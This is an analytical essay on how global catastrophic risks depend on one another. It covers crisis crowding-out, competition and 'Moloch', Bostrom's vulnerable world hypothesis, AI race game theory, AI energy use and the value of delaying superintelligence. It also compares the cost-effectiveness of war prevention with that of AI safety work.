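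To show that a government cut one budget to fund another, researchers need evidence of the decision itself. The British government provided this in February 2025, when it announced that it would cut foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income to pay for higher defence spending. Britain's climate finance comes largely out of its aid budget, so war in Europe probably did reduce the money available for climate projects abroad, though the government could have borrowed more or raised taxes instead. Where governments are less explicit, the next best test would be to compare countries that rearmed with similar ones that did not.

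### Diplomats, officials and leaders

Governments publish budgets but rarely record how diplomats spend their days, so the evidence about officials' time is thin and consists mostly of single events. In one very direct case of crowding out, the Iran war delayed Trump's visit to Beijing by about six weeks, but the meeting still took place.

Other crises did not delay the first international summit on AI safety. Britain held it on 1 and 2 November 2023, less than four weeks after Hamas attacked Israel and while Russia was still fighting in Ukraine. The United States and China attended, and 28 countries signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. But the declaration committed them to very little, so it does not show whether they would have had time to negotiate a treaty.

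Small countries should find it harder to cope with two crises at once. UN climate summits run many sessions at the same time. If a country sends three negotiators and six simultaneous sessions matter to it, it can cover half of them. If an emergency at home keeps one negotiator away, it can cover only a third. Losing one person would barely affect a country that sends sixty. Small island states reduce the problem by negotiating as a group and dividing the sessions among themselves. Attendance records from before and after a crisis could show how well this works.

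Governments also reduce their capacity for reasons unrelated to any emergency. In July 2025 the US State Department dismissed more than 1,300 people, including the last staff of its climate negotiating office. Budget cuts reduced the World Health Organization's staff by nearly a quarter by mid-2026, and member states warned that this was weakening its ability to respond to new outbreaks, Health Policy Watch reported. Losses like these could outlast a war, because negotiators and disease specialists take years to train.

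Leaders' time is easier to share between problems than money is. Once Trump and Xi had decided to meet about trade, adding AI to the agenda took perhaps an hour of their time. A crisis can also lead to meetings where officials deal with other subjects. The harder work comes afterwards, when officials have to decide which AI incidents the two governments will report and how to check those reports. Few officials understand both AI and arms control, and a war could move some of them to other duties.

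The data clearly show a shortage of only one of the four resources, attention, and that shortage was most severe in the first months of the pandemic. Worry about the climate fell slightly or not at all, and most of the funding cuts reflected governments' spending choices. The number of qualified officials may limit AI governance more than public attention does, but that is a guess until somebody measures how officials spend their time.

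## Is there a common cause that must be fixed first?

Money and officials are scarce even in years without wars or pandemics, so these crises cannot fully explain why governments neglect large dangers. Advocates of the strong claim think states and firms neglect safety because they are competing, and whoever stops to be careful falls behind. Their argument has four steps.

1. The worst human-made dangers all come from competition between states and between firms.
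2. As long as people go on inventing, this competition will keep producing new dangers.
3. A remedy for one danger leaves the competition in place.
4. Only a change in the competition itself can therefore make humanity safe for good.

### Why competition might be the source

In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 7*), Schmachtenberger compares people with other predators. When lions evolve to run slightly faster, they catch the slowest gazelles, so the next generation of gazelles is faster too. People can invent a better weapon or a larger fishing net within a few years, and nothing they hunt can adapt that quickly. Rivals then copy the invention and improve on it, so everyone's power to do harm keeps growing. He doubts that laws can solve this, because people who profit from doing harm can use the money to influence the law.

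The blogger Scott Alexander named this kind of competition after Moloch, a god associated in the Bible with child sacrifice. His essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes "multipolar traps", in which some competitors get ahead by giving up something they all value, and the others must copy them or drop out. In the end nobody is ahead, and everyone has lost something they valued. One of his examples is a toxic pesticide that makes coffee growers' customers sick but increases harvests, so growers who use it can undercut those who refuse.

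The historian Michael Bess (2022) applies similar reasoning to fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, engineered organisms and AI in *Planet in Peril*. He argues that each country races to develop such technologies for fear that a rival will get them first. He proposes turning the United Nations, step by step, into a democratic federal government by about 2150. It would deal with military security, climate change and dangerous technologies, and national governments would do most other things. Bess is less demanding than Schmachtenberger because he thinks even small cooperative measures make people safer straight away.

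### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, and they don't know what is left in the urn. If each major invention had a 1 in 500 chance of being black, the chance of at least one black ball in the next 500 draws would be 63 per cent.

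When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that a bomb would need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery. Governments there could not have kept the method secret for long or removed the ingredients from everyday life, and a few people would have used it to destroy cities.

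Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People and states also have many different motives, and a few would be willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation Bostrom means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade, so his hypothesis could be true even if no invention threatened human extinction.

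If anyone could make a weapon of mass destruction at home, states would have to stop almost every attempt. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a necklace of cameras and microphones, with AI monitoring the feeds for suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, this would cost roughly 1 per cent of world output. But police cannot prevent a war between governments, so if a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, only an authority able to restrain states could reliably prevent its use.

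Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He treats his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He concludes only that it gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and he leaves open whether the reasons against them are stronger. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories.

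### Do the dangers have one source?

Some of Bostrom's own cases do not involve competition. A person who releases a pathogen out of hatred is not trying to get ahead of a rival. A united world could also destroy itself by accident if its scientists missed a danger. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb had a yield of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Rivalry gave them a reason to test the bomb, but their mistake was about physics. Even climate change might continue under a single world government, since living voters would get the cheap energy and later generations would suffer most of the damage.

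A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their citizens. Giving governments more control over their citizens might therefore protect people against terrorists while making wars more destructive.

Schmachtenberger can explain some of the exceptions with the other source of danger he identifies, the fragility of built systems. But if the danger has several sources, there is less reason to expect one change to deal with them all.

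The same weakness in how people respond can make different dangers harder to deal with, even if those dangers have no common cause. Yang and Sandberg (2023) argue in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* that the response to most of them depends on how well groups combine what their members know. They describe experiments in which small groups that did well at one kind of task tended to do well at others, and a single factor explained 43 per cent of the variation in performance. How members interacted, for example whether they spoke for similar amounts of time, mattered more than how clever they were. Results from small groups may not apply to governments. If they do, better decision-making would help against many dangers at once, even without first ending competition.

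### A race between two states

A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking uses an arms race to explain Moloch. Countries would be better off if they all spent less on weapons, but none wants to be the only one to do so. A race to build AI could work the same way. In the table below, states A and B each choose either to develop AI carefully or to race. The scores are invented and run from 0 for a catastrophe to 4 for a lasting lead, with A's score first.

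| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A scores 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and score 2, although they would both score 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

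Now suppose the two states agree to be careful and allow inspections. Inspectors have a 75 per cent chance of detecting cheating early enough for the other state to catch up, in which case both end up racing and score 2. Cheating is then worth 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5, less than the 3 for staying careful, so neither state gains by cheating if it expects the other to keep the agreement. Any chance of detection above 50 per cent gives the same result, even though the states are still rivals and no world government exists.

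Fear of a shared accident can have the same effect. Suppose there are no inspectors, but each state that races has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for both. Racing against a careful rival is then worth 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, which is again less than 3. This deters racing only if the chance of an accident is above 25 per cent and leaders believe that it is. Bostrom thinks the scientists who built the atomic bomb might have tested it even if they had calculated a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, because they feared Germany would get a bomb first. With these scores, a 1 per cent risk lowers the value of racing only from 4 to 3.96.

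Neither change guarantees cooperation. If A expects B to race, A still does better by racing too, whether the change is the inspectors or the 30 per cent accident risk. The two states therefore need a way to become careful together, such as a treaty that each expects the other to keep. Inspectors might also detect fewer than half of all violations, since it is hard to tell from outside what an AI model can do.

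Some of Alexander's critics think he underestimates people's decency. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that niceness could win if people were 95 per cent selfish instead of completely selfish. That much concern for others might stop a coffee grower from poisoning customers, but it would not stop the race in the table. State A would prefer to be careful only if it cared about B's score more than half as much as its own.

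*Moloch Hasn't Won* objects more generally that the actual world does not work the way Alexander's reasoning implies. Coffee growers, for example, also have to worry about regulators, lawsuits and their reputations. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas* interprets Alexander's traps as evolution, in which less scrupulous competitors replace the others. This mechanism should be even weaker for states than for firms, because a firm that spends too much on safety may go bankrupt, but a country that falls behind in technology usually survives. A race for AI would be closer to Alexander's model if the winner could dominate everyone else permanently.

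### Many emitters and a few AI developers

Climate change involves far more people than a race between two states. Bostrom thinks an action that saved each person less than 1 per cent of their income might tempt half of humanity, even if the combined effect was disastrous. Governments face a similar temptation. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, of which $2 falls on one country. A selfish government there would pay no more than $2 to cut a tonne.

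Cheaper technology can change this without any agreement. If solar power costs less than coal, the same selfish government will choose it. Schmachtenberger objects that people respond to greater efficiency by finding new uses for energy, so they may use more in total. This is a good objection to relying on cars that burn less petrol, but it matters less when electric cars running on clean power replace petrol cars altogether.

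Only a few companies and countries can build the most advanced AI, so an agreement to limit it would need fewer members than a climate agreement. A government that lost control of an AI system could lose its own country, whereas most of the damage from its carbon emissions falls on other people. But a climate agreement can survive a few cheats, because emissions build up slowly and governments can penalise polluters afterwards. An AI agreement could fail because of one cheat if a single AI system could cause an existential catastrophe.

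Bess expects AI and synthetic biology to spread to many laboratories and firms, because they will be much easier to build and hide than nuclear weapons. If AI spread this widely, governments would have to control many private groups as well as agree among themselves.

### Will new dangers keep coming?

Bess quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected each defence to bring a new danger. Microscopic robots would protect people from engineered viruses in the 2020s, but the robots could become a threat. AI would protect people from dangerous robots, but unfriendly AI would be an even greater threat. The robots have not arrived on schedule, but the strong claim depends on a sequence like this continuing.

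Bess replies that people choose which technologies to develop. In the 1950s some writers expected supersonic passenger planes to be common by 2000. Engineers built Concorde, but it cost too much to run, and today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s. This example is weaker than it looks, because air forces kept buying supersonic fighters. Airlines could give up speed because passengers preferred cheap tickets, but an air force that gave it up risked being slower than its enemy.

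People may also be able to make inventing safer without stopping it. Bostrom suggests imagining that the balls in the urn have different textures, which hint at their colour before anyone draws them. Researchers could then speed up work on protections, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks, and delay work that would make weapons easier to build. If they did this well, the danger from each new invention might fall. Nobody has shown that this danger is falling or that it must stay high.

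Ord estimates that the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers this century is a third as large as the risk from AI. Over many centuries, unforeseen dangers could matter much more.

### What successes against single dangers show

Governments used a treaty to phase out nearly all the gases that destroy the ozone layer, without first ending their rivalry. The danger was human-made, they reduced it on purpose, and it has stayed low. This shows that a competitive world can control at least one serious danger. The example is less decisive against the strong claim, because ozone loss may never have threatened human extinction. Bostrom notes that some of the same gases strongly warm the climate, so the treaty also helped with a second danger. Smallpox eradication is a weaker counterexample because the disease was natural.

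Schmachtenberger can answer that these successes only delayed catastrophe, since saving the ozone layer did nothing to stop states and companies from racing to build AI. But he would then be giving up part of the strong claim. He would be accepting that people can reduce one danger to a tolerable level while others stay high, and predicting only that the total risk will not stay low.

Narrow agreements can sometimes change the competition between countries. After centuries of war among Western European countries, six of them put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in the early 1950s. About four decades later, the members of the European Community signed the Maastricht Treaty, and Bess considers war between them now about as unlikely as war between the United States and Canada.

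On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt suggested a less radical alternative to redesigning civilisation, in which governments would tax pollution at its full cost and reduce the influence of money on politics. He also mentioned the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that manage shared resources successfully within competitive economies. Schmachtenberger called this approach formally impossible. That is too strong, because the rules on ozone held even though chemical companies had money at stake. He may still be right that companies weaken most such rules, especially when they have no profitable substitute to sell. Rutt, though sympathetic, called Schmachtenberger's proposed new system a very rough sketch, which makes it hard to judge whether it would do better.

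### The danger of a world government

Competition would also make a world government hard to create. If states do not trust each other enough to allow inspections of AI laboratories, they are even less likely to hand over control of their armies. Bostrom notes that the superpowers could have greatly reduced the danger of nuclear war by scrapping most of their weapons, and might have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but after decades of effort they achieved only limited disarmament. He concludes that it would be unwise to wait for a new danger before building stronger institutions. But the same history makes it doubtful that states would build them even with plenty of warning.

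A world government that did succeed might become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Alexander sees a trade-off between tyranny and a failure to coordinate. He writes, in a passage quoted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, that someone could coordinate everything perfectly, "but then you risk Stalin". Foreign armies have overthrown some dictators, and others fell after their subjects saw that people lived better elsewhere, but a world dictatorship would face neither threat.

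Schmachtenberger shares this worry. According to P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, he sees civilisation heading towards one of two kinds of failure. One is a cascading breakdown. *AI the Metacrisis* (2023) describes the other as oppressive control in response to the chaos. He hopes for a third outcome that avoids both. Bess would limit a world government's powers and make it answerable to voters and member states. Bostrom suggests surveillance systems that work only when several independent bodies give permission. These safeguards would help, but nobody has tested them on a government with no rivals.

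The table gives a rough estimate of the highest chance of permanent tyranny at which creating a world government would still be the better choice. Suppose the total existential risk would otherwise stay at Ord's 1 in 6 per century, and a world government would remove nine-tenths of it. Suppose also that the chance of tyranny is a one-off risk of creating the government, and that permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction.

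| Alternative to a world government | Counting one century | Counting ten centuries |
|---|---|---|
| No new safeguards | 15% | 81% |
| Narrower safeguards that halve the risk | 7% | 50% |

People who expect the risk to stay high for centuries can therefore justify extreme remedies. Their case is weaker if the risk would halve every century anyway, because the 81 per cent would then fall to about 27 per cent. A world government might also turn tyrannical long after its founding. If the chance of this were the same in every century and the other risks stayed constant, the limit in the first row would be 15 per cent per century, however many centuries we counted.

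### The long run and the next decade

The argument about a common cause is strongest over the long run, because even a risk that never grows is eventually fatal. Lasting safety therefore requires either fewer dangerous inventions or institutions that can respond to new ones quickly. Those institutions might have to restrain competition between states, but nobody has shown that they must end it or that a world government is necessary.

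None of this can happen quickly enough to control the AI systems that companies will build in the next ten years. Bess's schedule runs to 2150. In 2022, he thought that AI would probably do nothing worse than take people's jobs for another decade or two, and that the serious danger was three to five decades away. AI has advanced much faster than he expected. Ways of detecting secret AI projects and evidence that convinces rival governments an accident would harm them too could make caution more attractive within the present system.

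Restricting access to dangerous tools would do more to prevent engineered pandemics than trying to reduce the number of people who want to kill everyone. Bostrom estimates that halving that number would cut the risk from easily made weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. Devastating civilisation might take one such person or many thousands, depending on the weapon, and halving their number helps only if too few remain to do it. He suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. Governments could require this without settling their other disputes, though if one country refused to join, customers could buy their DNA there.

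## Would making AI safe solve the other risks?

Reforming how states compete would take decades at best, so some people put their hopes in AI itself. If engineers could build a very capable AI and keep it safe, it might find vaccines for new diseases, cheap ways to stop global warming, and terms on which rival states could disarm. In that case, solving one risk would solve the rest, and anyone worried about the climate or nuclear war should work on AI first.

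### The case for putting AI first

Bostrom made this argument in 2003, in an essay on the ethics of advanced AI. He thought people would probably eventually build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds in almost every field. If it came before other dangerous technologies and was friendly, it could protect people from them. Otherwise, humanity would have to survive those technologies first and then the superintelligence too.

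In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese uses Ord's figures to put the risk this century at 10 per cent from AI and about 8 per cent from other new technologies. If advanced AI arrived last, the total risk would be 1 − 0.92 × 0.90, or 17.2 per cent. If it arrived first, and making it safe removed all the other dangers, the total would be 10 per cent. But hurrying leaves less time to make AI safe, and the advantage disappears if haste raises the AI risk above 17.2 per cent.

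Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, used to describe its plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In 2018 he said he would be very pessimistic about the world if something like AI were not on its way. He argued that problems such as climate change and disease required a huge improvement in either human behaviour or technology, and he saw little hope of better behaviour given the politics of the day.

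Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, also ranks AI above everything else, but because he expects it to go wrong. He and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, which would end all work on other problems. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should prioritize preventing extinction from AI over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

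Putting AI first can therefore mean either building it quickly or stopping anyone from building it. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky cannot count on superintelligence to help with climate change until researchers find much safer ways to build it, so the other risks still need their own solutions.

AI may also come first in time, though forecasts disagree about when. In a 2016 survey that Ord described to the interviewer Andy Fitch, more than 300 machine-learning researchers on average gave an even chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In a larger survey in late 2023, the date for the same odds was 2047. In 2022, when McAleese was writing, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected the first general AI system by 2041. By July 2026 their estimate had moved to October 2032. The Metaculus dates are earlier than the surveys' partly because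 its question sets an easier test than doing every task.

On any of these forecasts, AI would arrive before the worst effects of climate change. That is a reason to start work on AI safety early, but it does little to justify postponing climate policy, because ten more years of carbon dioxide emissions at today's rate of about 40 billion tonnes a year would add roughly 0.2°C of warming. That warming would be very hard to reverse if AI came late or failed to help.

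### AI's energy use and what it could save

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.5 per cent of the world's supply. Their consumption grew by 17 per cent that year, and that of AI-focused centres grew by half, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But people are using AI more, and newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

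In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under the policies governments have announced, with AI accounting for about three-quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026)). Its 2025 projection, in *Energy demand from AI*, was 945 terawatt-hours. The figure has barely changed even though investment has risen sharply, because shortages of memory chips, power equipment and grid connections limit how fast companies can build.

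Emissions from data centres are expected to rise by 70 per cent by 2030, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. Their electricity use would roughly double, so each unit of electricity would cause about a sixth less carbon dioxide than today. Gas would supply about 60 per cent of the electricity for American AI data centres, and coal about half of it for Chinese ones.

AI can also save energy, for example by running factories more efficiently. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3 per cent of the energy that consumers and businesses use, if companies and governments remove the barriers to adopting them. But AI could make economies grow faster, which the IEA thinks would raise energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent.

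The table converts these estimates into carbon dioxide emissions, assuming that a 1 per cent change in energy use changes emissions by 1 per cent of today's energy-related total of about 38 billion tonnes a year.

| Effect in 2035 | Change in yearly emissions, billions of tonnes |
|---|---|
| Energy savings from AI, if the barriers fall | −1.1 |
| Emissions from all data centres | +0.35 |
| Faster economic growth because of AI | +0.4 to +1.5 |
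| Total | −0.4 to +0.7 |

On these assumptions, AI could either lower or raise emissions. The conversion probably overstates the emissions AI would add, because the data centre figure includes ordinary computing and much of the extra growth would come from rich countries' service industries, which use relatively little energy. But the savings depend on changes that companies and governments may not make.

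Nicholas Stern and colleagues were more optimistic in 2025, estimating that AI could speed up the spread of cleaner technology in electricity, food and road transport enough to cut yearly emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes by 2035. Even the higher figure is only about a seventh of today's emissions from energy. None of these estimates covers what a superintelligence might invent, so they cannot refute Hassabis's hope, but they suggest that AI short of superintelligence would leave most of the climate problem unsolved.

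### Which obstacles are technical and which are political

*IEA* (Evans, 2026), a Carbon Brief article on the International Energy Agency's latest outlook, reports that the world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. The outlook also describes a path on which warming peaks at about 1.7°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The difference depends heavily on government choices, though better technology would make the lower path cheaper.

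| Obstacle | How better AI could help | What people would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Energy companies lack digital skills | It could do much of the skilled work | Whether to trust it with essential equipment |
| Utilities do not share their data | It could manage with less data | Who may see the data |
| Power grids are too small | It could get more out of existing lines | Where to build new lines and who pays |
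| Poor countries need flood defences | It could design cheaper ones | Which countries pay |
| Some governments depend on oil income | It could make alternatives cheaper | Whether to compensate exporters |

Energy companies surveyed by the IEA named a lack of digital skills as their biggest barrier to using AI. More capable AI might largely remove that barrier. But only a tenth of the world's electricity use falls under policies that make electricity data openly available, and changing this requires new rules. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, says that energy policies and technologies matter more for future energy demand than any economic growth caused by AI.

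Cheaper technology can sometimes make a political agreement possible and still leave open who pays. Suppose flood defences cost $100 billion, rich countries will contribute at most $30 billion, and the countries at risk can afford $10 billion. If AI halves the cost to $50 billion, the two groups together are still $10 billion short. If it cuts the cost to $35 billion, their combined $40 billion is enough, but they still have to agree on how to divide the bill.

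Cutting emissions requires less agreement than sharing the cost of adaptation, because a country can buy cheap solar panels without asking anyone else. Governments failed to adopt the 35-by-35 electrification target at COP31, but Fatih Birol, the head of the International Energy Agency (IEA), told Evans that the oil shock was "turbocharging" electrification. According to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), solar panels will generate more electricity than coal plants by 2035 under announced policies.

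A superintelligence might find a very cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Governments would then have to agree on how cool to make the planet, and a cold country might want less cooling than a low-lying one.

### New dangers from AI that stays under control

Whether making AI safe would solve the other risks depends partly on what "safe" means. McAleese defines an aligned superintelligence as one that poses no existential risk itself, and he assumes it would be powerful enough to eliminate all the others. If somebody builds such a system and lets it act, safe AI is enough. But people often mean only that an AI does what its operators want and stays under their control. Those operators could still tell it to design a weapon or help them seize power.

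*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that advanced AI would bring many dangers at once even if nobody lost control of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce about a century of technological progress in a decade. In their summary of the paper, they say this would happen even if computing power soon stopped growing and AI did not speed up its own development. The dangers they list include new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, and a small group permanently imposing its values on everyone else.

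Such speed would leave little time for diplomacy. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States did. If technology had moved ten times as fast, governments would have had about five months to agree on controls before a second country had the bomb. They had far more time than that to negotiate the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and it still failed.

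A dictatorship might also become easier to establish. A ruler today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If obedient AI systems did that work instead, a few people could hold power without much support, and the AI's reliability would strengthen their position.

AI might speed up protection as well as danger. It could design vaccines within days, check whether states were keeping a treaty, and suggest compromises that human negotiators had missed. But people would still have to test and manufacture the vaccines, and parliaments would still have to approve the treaty. Forethought, the research institute that published the paper, accepts that aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems, but points out that others will arrive before it exists. Some remedies also work only if adopted in advance. While nobody knows who will build advanced AI first, governments may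 agree to share power after it arrives, but whoever builds it first would have much less reason to agree afterwards.

This argument depends on a forecast of extremely fast progress, which nobody has yet observed. If AI only doubled the speed of research, governments would have a much better chance of keeping up. Nobody yet knows whether protective technology would advance faster than weapons.

Technical ability alone cannot remove some dangers, such as nuclear war. Governments already know how to dismantle warheads. AI might help them verify disarmament, but if a nuclear state refused to disarm, a superintelligence could remove its weapons only by force. Other countries would reasonably see that as an attack, or as the start of a world government they had not chosen.

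Controlled AI would be enough to deal with the other risks only if the people in charge of it used it to protect everyone, and if rival governments either accepted this or could not prevent it. Making the system reliable does not guarantee either condition.

### What a year's delay would do

Whether people should hurry towards safe AI depends on the difference between state risks and transition risks. Bostrom calls nuclear war and asteroid strikes state risks because they could happen in any year, so the total chance of one grows for as long as humanity remains exposed. The arrival of superintelligence is a transition risk, which humanity faces once, and waiting does not by itself increase it. Fitch concludes in his interview with Ord that people should end state risks quickly but manage transitions carefully.

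The two pieces of advice conflict if a safe superintelligence would end the state risks. Each year of delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but also exposes humanity to those risks for another year.

McAleese compares the two effects. He guesses that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This is lower than the 90 per cent or more he thinks possible with no safety research, and higher than Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for the century, which allows for future research. He assumes that each year of research lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years.

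Ord estimates the total natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 per cent per year. Delaying superintelligence by a year would add that much natural risk, while the extra year of research would reduce AI risk by one percentage point. Including nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage raises the yearly risk to about 0.003 per cent, which is still only about 1/300 of the reduction in AI risk. Over the 50 years, these dangers would add up to less than 0.2 per cent.

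McAleese estimates that delaying AI stops being worthwhile when the other risks reach about 1 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe over a century would be 63 per cent, nearly four times Ord's estimate for all risks combined.

The exact break-even value is slightly higher. Let a be the AI risk now, d the reduction from one more year of research, and s the yearly risk from everything else. Humanity's chance of surviving is 1 − a if superintelligence arrives now, and (1 − s)(1 − a + d) if it arrives a year later. Delay therefore helps when

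s < d / (1 − a + d)

If the AI risk is 50 per cent and research lowers it by 1 percentage point, the break-even value is just under 2 per cent a year. If the AI risk is 10 per cent, the break-even value is 1.1 per cent. Both values are above 1 per cent because another catastrophe makes no difference in futures where AI would have been fatal anyway.

The table starts with an AI risk of 50 per cent and shows how one year's delay changes the chance of survival, in percentage points.

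| Yearly risk from other dangers | If research removes 1 point a year | If research removes 0.1 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (natural risks) | +1.00 | +0.10 |
| 0.003% (with nuclear war and climate change) | +1.00 | +0.10 |
| 0.08% (new technologies other than AI) | +0.96 | +0.06 |
| 0.2% | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1% | +0.49 | −0.40 |
| 2% | −0.02 | −0.90 |

The third row spreads the 8 per cent risk from other new technologies evenly over a century. If that whole risk fell within the next ten years, it would be about 0.8 per cent a year, close to McAleese's break-even value. This could happen if engineered pandemics became easy to cause long before anyone built a superintelligence. But if AI research produced such weapons, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, delaying AI would delay them too.

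The possibility of war makes waiting more dangerous, even if war would not end humanity's future directly. Clare's estimate of a 45 per cent chance of a great power war by 2100 comes to about 0.8 per cent a year. If war triples the AI risk from 6.3 to 18.8 per cent, as in the earlier example, another year of waiting would add about 0.1 percentage points to that risk. This would cancel a tenth of the gain McAleese expects from a year's research, or all of the gain if a year's research lowered the risk by only 0.1 points.

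The weakest number in the calculation is the 1 point a year, because nobody has measured how quickly research reduces the risk. Progress could slow once researchers had solved the easier problems. McAleese also warns that computers would keep getting cheaper during a delay, so more organisations could build a superintelligence once the delay ended. Some of them might not be able to afford a safety team. The figures support delay only if people use the time well and can stop others from building a superintelligence in the meantime.

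### Making AI safe while other dangers remain

By Ord's estimates, humanity would probably survive long enough to make AI safe without first eliminating any other danger. Nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters would be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe in the meantime, even if the work took 50 years. Laboratories can also study how to control AI while nuclear weapons exist and climate policy remains unresolved.

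The other dangers could slow the work of making AI safe or make it less effective, especially if the leading AI powers went to war and began to race in secret. Suppose a year of peacetime research lowers the AI risk by 1 percentage point, but a year of wartime racing raises it by 1 point. A three-year war would then leave the AI risk 6 points higher than three years of peace. Avoiding such a war would matter most in the years just before superintelligence, when there would be little time to repair the damage. But peace would be necessary for safe AI only if safeguards could not work in wartime.

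## How dependence should change what people work on

Preventing a war could be a better use of money than working on AI directly, even if peace isn't necessary for making AI safe. To compare two projects, a funder can estimate each one's direct effect on a risk, add its effects through other risks, and divide the total by the cost. The funder should then vary the uncertain numbers and see whether the choice changes.

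### AI safety or war prevention

In the earlier worked example, the risk of an AI catastrophe was 10 per cent and the chance of a great power war was 30 per cent. A project that cuts the AI risk by a twentieth lowers it by 0.5 percentage points. A project that cuts the chance of war by a twentieth lowers that chance by 1.5 points. If war multiplies the AI risk by 1.5, that risk is 4.3 points higher in war than in peace, so the war project lowers the AI risk by 1.5 per cent of 4.3 points, or about 0.07 points. If war triples the AI risk, the gap is 12.5 points and the war project lowers the AI risk by about 0.19 points.

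Preventing war also reduces other dangers. The table assumes that war multiplies Ord's 3.3 per cent risk from engineered pandemics by the same factor as the AI risk. It also includes Clare's estimate of war's direct existential risk, using the low end of his range (0.05 per cent) in the cautious column and the high end (2 per cent) in the generous one.

| Risk reduced by cutting the chance of war by a twentieth | Cautious: war multiplies risks by 1.5 | Generous: war multiplies risks by 3 |
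|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.07 points | 0.19 points |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.02 points | 0.06 points |
| Catastrophe caused directly by war | Less than 0.01 points | 0.10 points |
| Total | 0.09 points | 0.35 points |

The totals may be slightly too high, because Clare's range already includes AI and biological weapons used in a war. Even these totals are below the 0.5 points the AI project saves. War prevention is the better use of money only if it costs less than 18 per cent as much as the AI project on the cautious assumptions, or less than 70 per cent as much on the generous ones.

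Preventing war probably costs more than reducing AI risk directly. In his guide for 80,000 Hours, Clare guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk by the same amount. If the AI project cost $1 billion and the war project $10 billion, each billion spent on AI would save 0.5 points, while each billion spent on preventing war would save between 0.01 and 0.04 points.

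Clare reaches a conclusion more favourable to war prevention, though he calls his calculation very rough. He counts five routes from great power conflict to existential catastrophe, so less conflict would reduce five risks. He reckons that preventing war has five times the benefit of working on a single risk but takes ten times the effort, which makes it half as good, and he advises people to choose war prevention only if they would be at least two or three times more effective at it. This appears to assume that a 5 per cent cut in conflict reduces each of the five risks by 5 per cent. In the worked example, that cut reduces the AI risk by less than 2 per cent even if war triples that risk, because an AI catastrophe can also happen in peacetime.

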